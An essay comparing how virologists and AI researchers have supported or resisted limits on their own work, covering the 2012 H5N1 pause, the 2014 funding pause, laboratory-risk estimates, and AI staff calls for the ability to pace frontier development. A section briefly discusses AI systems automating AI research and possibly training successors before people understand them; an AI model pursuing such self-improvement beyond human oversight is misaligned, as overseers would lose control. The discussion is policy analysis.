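# How scientists come to support or resist restrictions on their own research: virologists and AI researchers compared

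## What is being restricted, and what counts as self-restraint?

Scientists sometimes agree to stop or slow research they think is too dangerous, and sometimes resist when a government or their colleagues ask them to. Virologists have disputed since 2011 whether anyone should run experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. AI researchers have argued, increasingly since 2023, about whether their field should slow down before it builds systems that people cannot control.

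On 28 July 2026, the US government released a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026), the head of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, described the ban as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The same day, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement asking Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the number of signatures a day later. Virologists and AI researchers were mostly answering different questions, so these events can't simply be read as one profession resisting restraint while the other asks for it.

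### Gain-of-function research

In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), a broad group of working virologists credited more than sixty years of research in their field with vaccines and antiviral drugs. Some of that research involves changing an organism's genes to see what it can then do. Biologists call it gain of function when the organism acquires a new or stronger trait. The U.S. Government (2014) used a similarly broad definition in an FAQ: "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". Most such work causes no alarm. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) cited the examples of crops that resist pests, microbes that make human insulin, and immune cells that fight cancer better.

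The dispute is about a much smaller class of research. A month before that broad definition, the U.S. Government (2014) had used "gain-of-function" in the text of its funding pause to mean "research that improves the ability of a pathogen to cause disease". Some virologists define the term even more narrowly. Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa told Schmidt (2021), in *Gain-of-function research*, that if the term means making a virus more virulent or transmissible in humans, nobody has ever done it.

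People can therefore disagree in good faith about how to classify the same experiment. Schmidt's example is a US-funded project in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Senator Rand Paul said the work fell under the 2014 pause, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that paid for it, said it did not. The pause covered "SARS" viruses, and the parent virus was a close relative of SARS, about 90% similar. Some of the combined viruses were more harmful to mice than the parent, but nobody knows whether they would have been more harmful to people. Schmidt found no consensus among researchers on who was right.

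A second term, dual-use research of concern, covers life-science work done for good ends whose results someone could readily use to cause serious harm. It comes from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board for nine years, thought the definition useful for excluding cancer research and most other biology from the debate, but much less useful for deciding which research to include. The definition depends on what one can "reasonably" anticipate, which in their view requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors are not equipped to make.

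The current American term is dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project has to meet two tests to count. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or vaccination against it
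- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or more transmissible
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The second test is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", for example a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Another category, "potential" dangerous research, can still receive funding after review. It covers work that experts would expect to produce such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Researchers therefore have to distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial likelihood, but the government did not quantify either.

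Few papers that use the term "gain of function" describe dangerous research. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) collected 20,099 papers with the term in the title or abstract. Nearly three quarters concerned human genes, in fields such as cancer and neurobiology, and mentioned no microbe. Software and then human readers cut the rest down to 145 that appeared dangerous by the seven outcomes, less than 1% of the total. Of these, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy pieces, and 47 were experiments on drug resistance, most of which traced how resistance arises in microbes that already had it. The team judged 15 of the remaining 39 experimental papers to be dangerous gain-of-function research.

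Godbold and colleagues also found 62 papers in which researchers gave one microbe a trait linked to disease in another. Most of these met the seven-outcome definition, but only a dozen used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. A rule based on the phrase would cover cancer genetics and miss most of the research it was meant to restrict.

Judging by substance is also hard. Three evaluators, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, assessed 22 virus papers. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on seven. (The published results list one poxvirus paper twice, once as unanimous and once as split.) Their task was easier than a funder's, because they could read the finished papers, while a funder must decide from a proposal. The count of 15 is not an estimate of what the 2026 ban would stop, because the keyword filter may have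 missed papers and the team did not separately score the test of societal consequences.

According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, US agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possibly dangerous, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Godbold and colleagues' review suggests one reason so many were tuberculosis projects. Researchers often study the tuberculosis bacterium's genes in a harmless relative because it grows faster and needs less containment, but this technically gives a microbe a new disease-related function. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could be either too lax or too strict in practice.

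### Frontier AI and automated AI research

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee model training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

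Automated AI research means AI systems doing much of this work themselves. Progress has been substantial in engineering. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, though the company concedes that lines of code overstate productivity. On the research side, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety and measured how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they could close. The agents closed 97% of it, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic's staff are still clearly better at choosing goals.

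If that part were automated too, a model could design and train its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. OpenAI has raised similar concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The fear is that each new model would arrive before anyone understood the previous one.

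The virology rules restrict certain experiments that most virologists never perform, whereas a pause in frontier AI development would stop the central work of the companies concerned. Schmidt counts 18 laboratories affected by the 2014 virology pause. But AI researchers have mostly discussed a pause as something for the future, and that timing may matter more than how much work it would stop.

### Kinds of restriction

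In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree among themselves to stop, but the agreement is not legally binding. Influenza researchers began one in 2012 that lasted about a year, as Akst noted in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

A funding pause is a funder's decision to stop paying for a class of work, which stays legal for anyone with other money. The US government imposed one in October 2014 on certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the same announcement also encouraged researchers already doing such experiments to pause voluntarily, whoever funded them. Two scientists might therefore have stopped the same experiment that week, one for lack of a grant and the other by choice.

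The 2026 ban also works through funding, but it has no planned end. The government acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation. Even so, a university that takes federal life-science money must screen all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and can lose that money for up to five years for a violation.

Case-by-case review lets work go ahead if a panel approves it. The US government adopted such a system in 2017 for experiments that enhance potential pandemic pathogens, and the 2026 policy keeps a version for "potential" dangerous research. The scientist flags the project, a committee at the institution weighs its risks and benefits, a national board makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The board has 90 days to make its recommendation, where practicable.

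Limits on publication allow the experiment but restrict who learns the details. They have a poor record in biology. Imperiale and Casadevall recount that the NSABB first recommended removing genetic details from two influenza papers, then found that US policy since 1985 had required fundamental research to be either open or classified. The papers appeared in full in 2012. A year later, a medical journal withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin until there was an antidote. Existing antisera turned out to work against it. While the sequence was withheld, other laboratories could not check the original finding or start on countermeasures.

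A legal prohibition applies to research no matter who funds it. Florida Statutes' *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) bans research on pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent, and the state's health department can go to court to stop violations. Supporters of an AI halt have asked for a comparable ban. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

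### Four questions to ask of any statement

Beyond the kind of restriction, what a scientist has agreed to depends mostly on who would impose it, whose work it would stop, whether it applies now or only under some future condition, and who decides when it ends. In its essay, Anthropic similarly writes that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Almost any virologist or AI researcher could sign a hypothetical statement such as "Research that could cause a global catastrophe should not go ahead until it is shown to be safe." The same person, with the same beliefs about the danger, could also oppose it if its terms were defined differently.

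| Question | Filled in so that the scientist signs | Filled in so that the scientist objects |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it? | Researchers, by agreement | The agency that pays their salaries |
| Whose work stops? | Every competitor's, along with their own | Theirs alone |
| When does it apply? | If independent tests find a serious danger | From Monday |
| Who ends it? | A panel of experts in the field, at a set date | Officials, with no deadline |

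Real statements leave some of these cells blank. The superintelligence prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", but its text names no one to decide when those conditions are met. The 2014 pause had a clear decision-maker but no end date. It would run until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. The AI employees of July 2026 wanted the ability to brake but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Comparing their signatures with virologists' objections to an immediate halt therefore means comparing responses to different proposals, one from the left column and one from the right.

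### Opinion, statement and conduct

Holding a view, signing a text and stopping work are three separate acts, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

Serious researchers sometimes sign texts they largely reject. The best example is the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for caution. The study shows that such cases exist, but it was a student project with a small,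 self-selected sample, so its proportions are unreliable.

The opposite gap also exists, since people hold views they will not put their names to. In the copy of the July 2026 list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) quoted a rough tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text.

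Even conduct, which seems the firmest evidence, has to be classified carefully. Self-restraint here means voluntarily forgoing or delaying work that one could do. A laboratory that stops because it has lost its grant does not qualify, and neither does a scientist who supports a rule for others to enforce. The chilling effect, in which researchers avoid lawful work for fear of controversy, delay or punishment, is harder to classify because outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from restraint motivated by conscience. Godbold and colleagues think it likely that uncertainty over the new definition already makes scientists hesitate to submit important proposals.

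People can also sincerely favour a halt and keep working, because each party may be willing to hold back only if sure that the others will. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Anthropic describes its position in these terms: it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it argues that stopping alone would mainly change who leads. Nobody can yet verify such a halt, so the company carries on, and its continued work doesn't show whether it holds the condition sincerely or merely finds it convenient.

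## Why did influenza researchers pause in 2012, and why did many virologists object in 2014?

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments. Two and a half years later, seven of them helped found a group that opposed new limits on research with dangerous pathogens. These positions were compatible because the 2012 signatories had never said their experiments were too dangerous to do. They had accepted a short, narrow pause that they could end themselves.

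### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so while staying just as lethal. Two NIH-funded teams set out to learn whether that could happen, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to find genetic changes that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses.

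Both teams made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's virus needed fewer than ten mutations. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* attributes much of the intense press coverage that followed to that phrase.

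The NSABB could only advise on publication, not forbid it. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would help someone misuse the research. It reversed itself in March 2012, after the papers were revised. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the other, Fouchier's (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

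With partial publication ruled out, the board had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, described the meeting to Undark for *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. He voted to publish because the findings might help health officials spot dangerous viruses in nature. Afterward, he sat alone in an airport terminal wondering "what if something bad does happen?"

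### Sixty days that became a year

The pause came between the board's two recommendations. On 20 January 2012, in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) promised that for 60 days they would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. The signatories came from several countries and included the leaders of both disputed studies.

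The researchers said they were pausing to allow time for discussion. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes their letter at length. They wrote that governments needed time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" that the work had raised, and that they wanted an international forum where they could explain its benefits. They called the public's fear of an escape "perceived" and assured readers that trained people had done the experiments in secure facilities. They did not offer to delay the papers.

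They also paused because they were worried about a government move to stop this kind of research. Fouchier acknowledged this and said it was "a pity that it has come to this". The 60-day length was a compromise too. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, said the researchers were concerned about an open-ended moratorium. Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai, another organiser, told AFP he hoped 60 days would be "ample time" (*Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt*, 2012). Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the NSABB, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to settle an international plan.

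Osterholm was right about the timing, as the researchers had to extend the pause. In October 2012 its three organisers argued for ending it in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), writing that some countries had reviewed their safety conditions and others had nearly done so. But the national reviews had not agreed on what was safe. An official Dutch commission still considered the enhanced level 3 containment at Erasmus MC appropriate, while Canada required level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people.

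On 23 January 2013, just over a year after the announcement, 40 scientists declared the pause over. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that the United States and Japan were not ready to resume. Fouchier planned to restart the part of his work that the NIH did not fund within weeks, but Kawaoka had to wait for American guidelines. The group had decided not to wait for the US government because nobody could say how long it would take. It issued its rules for funding such experiments on 21 February.

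Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, called the end of the pause "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had yet weighed the risks against the benefits. The signatories had never made that a condition for resuming. They had paused to explain their work, describe their safeguards and give governments time to review policy, and they judged for themselves when they had done enough. None of these aims required anyone to find the experiments safe.

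The pause was mostly self-restraint, at least at the start. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up experiments that were legal, funded and central to their research, and they held off for six times as long as they had first offered. But they acted partly to head off a ban, and the NIH and other US agencies announced on the first day that they would abide by the pause, which left American grantees little freedom to break it. The episode is good evidence that a small field can stop quickly, but weaker evidence that its members would have stopped without the threat of a ban.

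### Two statements in July 2014

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (May 2014), the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani made an ethical case against experiments that create such pathogens. They started from the Nuremberg Code, the founding statement of ethics for experiments on people, which allows research that risks human life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could achieve them. They argued that these experiments failed both tests.

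Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, also organised a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July, just after a run of accidents at US government laboratories. Undark reports that some of the roughly 20 participants wanted to call for a moratorium, while others thought a moratorium would be too hostile to experiment. They settled on a statement whose main demand was a risk assessment. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) wrote that researchers should curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of risks, benefits and safer alternatives. The group suggested using the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had proposed rules for their own work on recombinant DNA, as a model.

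Two weeks later a second group replied. In CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, Paul Duprex of Boston University said that he, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia and Sean Whelan of Harvard had long been discussing doing something like this. They felt that they could either stay quiet or explain what microbiology had achieved. The Cambridge statement was one of several things that prompted them to act.

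A bird flu blog reprinted the founders' statement in full as *Scientists For Science* (2014). They were confident that researchers could work safely on dangerous pathogens, and considered the work essential. They thought risk-benefit analyses were "difficult to assess accurately" because results often arrive unexpectedly and accumulate over years, and that the best protection was well-run laboratories, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done". The founders rejected the comparison with Asilomar, arguing that recombinant DNA research had hardly any rules in 1975, whereas dangerous pathogens were already heavily regulated.

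The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Both wanted experts to assess specific risks, and the Scientists for Science founders proposed that a neutral body such as the US National Academy of Sciences hold a meeting. The Cambridge signatories wanted the experiments to stop until someone had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks, while Scientists for Science wanted them to continue under the existing rules in the meantime.

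The two lists of founders give only names and institutions, but they differ sharply by discipline. Of the 18 original Cambridge signatories, four gave a school of public health as their affiliation. Others came from a health security centre, an institute of public law, a vaccine foundation and Third World Network, an advocacy group. The laboratory scientists included Ebright and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, but Imperiale appears to have been the only virologist. The 37 founders of Scientists for Science were mostly virologists. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, as well as people far from the influenza dispute, such as Harald zur Hausen, who won a Nobel Prize for linking papillomaviruses to cervical cancer.

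This comparison supports only a cautious conclusion, because each list began with its organisers' own contacts and nobody has sorted the hundreds of later signatures on each statement by field. Still, the gap between one virologist in 18 and a large majority of 37 is wide, and it matches how much each group of founders stood to lose from restrictions. Most of the Cambridge group did not do the experiments in question, and neither did most of the virologists on the other list, but those virologists worked in laboratories that a loosely written rule could have covered.

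Seven of the 39 researchers who declared the pause in the 2012 letter were founders of Scientists for Science: Fouchier, Kawaoka, García-Sastre, Wendy Barclay, Peter Doherty, Peter Palese and Stacey Schultz-Cherry. An eighth, Jeffery Taubenberger of the NIH, added his name within two days. None of the 39 was among the original Cambridge signatories. So the most prominent researchers who had volunteered to pause in 2012 opposed the call to stop in 2014, but most of the opponents were virologists whom nobody had asked to pause earlier.

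### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. Epstein notes that the pause applied to every agency, although only the health department was known to have funded such work. Agency heads could exempt research only if it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security.

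The pause affected 18 NIH projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) reported in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that more than 250 active projects had one of these viruses in the title, so the pause reached about 7% of them. By December, investigators were already negotiating with the NIH over which projects the pause covered. The agency released some of the work, but two projects stayed on hold until after the pause ended, more than three years later.

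Racaniello asked in disbelief on social media whether the administration thought the country should stop research on deadly pathogens. Most such research could continue under the order, but the scientists affected had some reason to read it broadly. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist who supported the pause, acknowledged that letters to some scientists might have covered work outside the definition, and asked the government to clarify the boundaries quickly. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza was on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus.

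Supporters of the pause also hardened their position. In December 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that backing the pause did not mean backing a permanent end to all the research it covered, although they already thought the balance "evidently unfavorable" for making bird flu more transmissible. The following month Lipsitch argued in *Scientific American* that research on potential pandemic pathogens should end altogether, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* reported. Virologists who suspected that the temporary halt might become permanent could now cite Lipsitch, the pause's best-known advocate.

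### How many deaths per laboratory-year?

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted numbers because two years of argument in words had settled nothing. Their method was to multiply the probability of an accident by its consequences, using four inputs:

- **Infection of a worker:** 0.2% per laboratory-year. US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years.
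- **Spread out of control after an infection:** 5% to 60%, from models of an escaped influenza virus.
- **Share of the world infected:** 24% to 38% of 7 billion people, as in past influenza pandemics.
- **Share of the infected who die:** 1% to 60%. The top figure is the death rate among known human cases of H5N1.

The first two inputs give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does such work. Multiplying by the possible death toll gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. That is an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and very rarely a great many people would. (The article gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, but its inputs yield about 17 million, and only a figure near 20 million produces the 2,000. It looks like a misprint that does not affect the result.)

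A second set of records, from the NIH's own infectious disease laboratories, listed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time years. This rate raised the estimate to between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons the result might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing these experiments often have better containment than ordinary level 3, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true rate at level 3 was probably higher.

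In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier recalculated the risk of infection for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections had involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He cut this tenfold for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs. He reduced the result by 65% for vaccination, and what remained by 80% for prompt antiviral drugs. For the ten people with access, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

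Next he lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed 100 times less virus, that quarantine would cut contacts by another factor of 100, and that the ferret-adapted virus would be half as transmissible as a pandemic strain. On these assumptions, a worker would become infected and pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this "negligible", noting that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

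| Highest estimate for one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker is infected | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that an infected worker spreads the virus | 60% | 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance per year of both | about 1 in 800 | 1 in 33 billion | 40 million-fold |

Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100, one for reduced shedding and one for quarantine. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of 4,000 instead of 40 million. The assumed death toll explains far less of it. Even with the worst pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, Fouchier's probabilities imply about one expected death per 20 laboratory-years.

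Quarantine and emergency drugs both depend on someone noticing an exposure, so it is a mistake to multiply their effects as if they were independent safeguards. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together could reduce the average chance of spread by at most a factor of ten, even if they worked perfectly in the other nine cases.

Lipsitch and Inglesby criticized the same weakness in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They pointed out that in three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent out dangerous material believing it was harmless. Good equipment and vaccinated workers at the laboratory that sends the material do not protect people at the laboratory that receives it. Where an exposure was noticed and treated quickly, they thought vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness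 by a factor of five to eight, not 100. They called the tenfold allowance for better facilities "arbitrary", though they agreed that some allowance was fair.

They also objected to Fouchier's starting point, which was that no virus infections had been observed in 2,044 laboratory-years. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is only slightly below the 0.2% they had used. Accidental virus infections had also occurred in laboratories at level 3 or above in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

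Fouchier's criticism of the original estimate is still partly valid. An average over American laboratories handling all kinds of pathogens is a poor guide to the risk at one purpose-built facility, and Fouchier only proposed restarting the work in laboratories with comparable safeguards. But his final figure, one outbreak in billions of years, isn't believable as an estimate of the whole risk, mostly because it leaves out many kinds of accident. If the chance of a mislabelled vial leaving the building and starting an outbreak were one in a million per year, that risk alone would be about 30,000 times his total.

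### What were the experiments good for?

Kawaoka thought the studies were already useful. He argued that if scientists know which mutations help H5N1 spread among mammals, officials monitoring wild birds and human cases can recognise a dangerous strain sooner. He also said the studies had shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Virologists at the CDC supported his claim about monitoring. They reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in viruses there, and had looked for the same mutations when judging the threat from H7N9, another bird flu that began killing people in 2013.

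Lipsitch doubted that anyone could read the markers reliably. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a change that makes one strain dangerous may do nothing in another. His doubts began with a drug-resistant influenza virus that spread worldwide in the late 2000s. Virologists had earlier put its key mutation into a common strain in the laboratory and found that it badly weakened the virus. But as the strain kept evolving in nature, the same mutation became an advantage.

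Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited the 2009 pandemic. The virus lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials relying on that mutation might have overlooked the virus. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic began. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before either experiment, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed policy.

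Their broader argument was that a funder could always spend the same money on safer influenza research or surveillance, so an experiment's benefit should be measured by how much more it would yield than those alternatives. This answers Racaniello's frequent point that nobody can predict where the next important result will come from, because safer experiments also produce unexpected results.

Some supporters claimed that no safer method could have proved that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals. That proof did not settle whether it could become transmissible among people. Palese, who had signed the 2012 pause and later helped found Scientists for Science, still pointed to the shortcomings of ferrets as a model for humans.

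Whether results in ferrets carry over to people is a difficult question for both sides, because the answer affects both the risk and the benefit of the experiments. The more closely ferrets predict what happens in people, the more useful the experiments' warnings are and the more dangerous the viruses they create. Lipsitch and Inglesby accused Fouchier of inconsistency, saying he had first announced one of the most dangerous viruses possible and later described it as unlikely to spread well in humans. Imperiale had noticed the shift in 2012, and told *Science* that what Fouchier was now saying differed from the paper.

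Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of the strains made in ferret experiments were dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which was still very high, but three out of four warnings based on those strains would be false. They concluded that the experiments might then be useless or even harmful for surveillance. That doesn't follow, because health officials could reasonably accept three false alarms for every real one, given how much harm a pandemic does. The better objection is that nobody knows whether even a quarter of the warnings based on these markers would be correct.

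In 2015 scientists from both sides of the dispute published a joint article, "Gain-of-function experiments: time for a real debate", in *Nature Reviews Microbiology*. Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale, Lipsitch and the microbiologist David Relman each answered the same questions separately, and they did not produce a shared position.

### What researchers disliked about the pause

During the pause, the government hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. Gryphon's staff interviewed 86 people, including influenza and coronavirus researchers (from graduate students to laboratory heads), scientists in other fields, officials and industry representatives. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) summarises what the interviewees said about the pause.

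Researchers who worked on potential pandemic pathogens differed widely on whether they would stay in the field. Some said they would stay whatever happened. Many said the controversy and the pause had made them much less keen to keep working with these viruses, even on research that nobody had restricted. A major reason was that they did not know what the next rules would allow or whether another pause would come, which made it risky to build a career or a student's thesis on the work. Julie Pfeiffer, a virologist and a founder of Scientists for Science, had earlier found something similar in an informal poll of graduate students and postdocs. More than a quarter said they were now less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS, 5% said they were more likely, and half had not changed their plans.

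Interviewees also complained that the definition was vague. Several institutions had read it cautiously and probably stopped projects they could have continued. One biotechnology company had suspended even exempt studies because it feared bad publicity. Researchers wanted the government to judge individual experiments instead of broad classes and to build on rules that researchers already followed. They also worried about losing grants and publications to foreign laboratories. Journal reviewers had asked some of them for experiments that the pause prevented.

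Researchers mostly objected to how the pause worked, and they also had a strong interest in safer methods. They said they would gladly use weakened or related viruses where possible, but often did not know whether the results would hold for the actual virus. Studies to check this were hard to fund and publish because they were not considered ground-breaking.

The summary is better evidence of the reasons researchers gave than of how many researchers shared them. Meyer and Casagrande wrote "many" and "several" without giving counts, and the people they interviewed had a stake in the policy that the interviews would inform.

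### The review rules of 2017

Ending the pause required two international symposia, Gryphon's assessment, NSABB recommendations in May 2016 and White House guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted its own rules in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, and could then fund the work again.

The new rules avoided the term "gain of function". They covered any project that researchers could reasonably expect to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen made more transmissible or virulent, so that it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt. A panel in the department, above the agency that wanted to fund the project, considered eight criteria. For example, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and there had to be no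 safer way to answer the question equally well.

Some researchers objected that nobody can reasonably anticipate the properties of a virus that does not exist yet, and that if they could, they would not need the experiment. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, because it makes no sense to finish the research to learn whether it should have started.

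The panel reviewed four proposals in seven years. It approved the two projects left over from the pause, with changes to reduce their risks. The department funded only the parts of a third that did not involve an enhanced pathogen, and the panel rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein notes that the low number surprised people who had helped design the system. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institution did research that might create enhanced pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant work never reached the panel.

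An anonymous scientist described to Undark what was probably the rejected proposal, a study of mutations in a weakened Covid-19 virus. The team applied for funding in February 2022 and was rejected in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long. Imperiale could not tell from a description whether the work should have counted as dangerous, but was sure the review had taken too long.

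### The four questions applied

| Question | 2012 pause | 2014 funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it? | The researchers, partly to avoid government action | The White House, through funding agencies |
| Whose work stopped? | The signatories' work on H5N1 spread among mammals | US-funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| When did it apply? | At once | At once |
| Who could end it? | The signatories, after a planned 60 days | The government, after adopting a new policy, with no date set |

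Both pauses took effect immediately, so timing cannot explain why researchers reacted to them so differently. The other three answers all changed between 2012 and 2014 in ways researchers would dislike.

Because laboratories compete, it matters which ones stop. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest kind of gain-of-function research. In 2012 the organisers could bring in the leading groups from several countries, so a laboratory that stopped had little fear that its main rivals would carry on, which solved the assurance problem for a while. The 2014 pause covered more viruses under a looser definition, but it applied only to scientists with American funding, so a researcher in Wisconsin had to stop while a competitor abroad with other funding did not.

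Control over when the pause ended probably mattered more. The organisers of the 2012 pause had asked for a fixed period because they feared an open-ended one, and when the period proved too short they decided for themselves how long to extend it. In 2014 they faced an open-ended pause. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) pointed out that an earlier NSABB proposal had taken almost five years to become policy. Unlike in 2014, no experiments were on hold during that wait.

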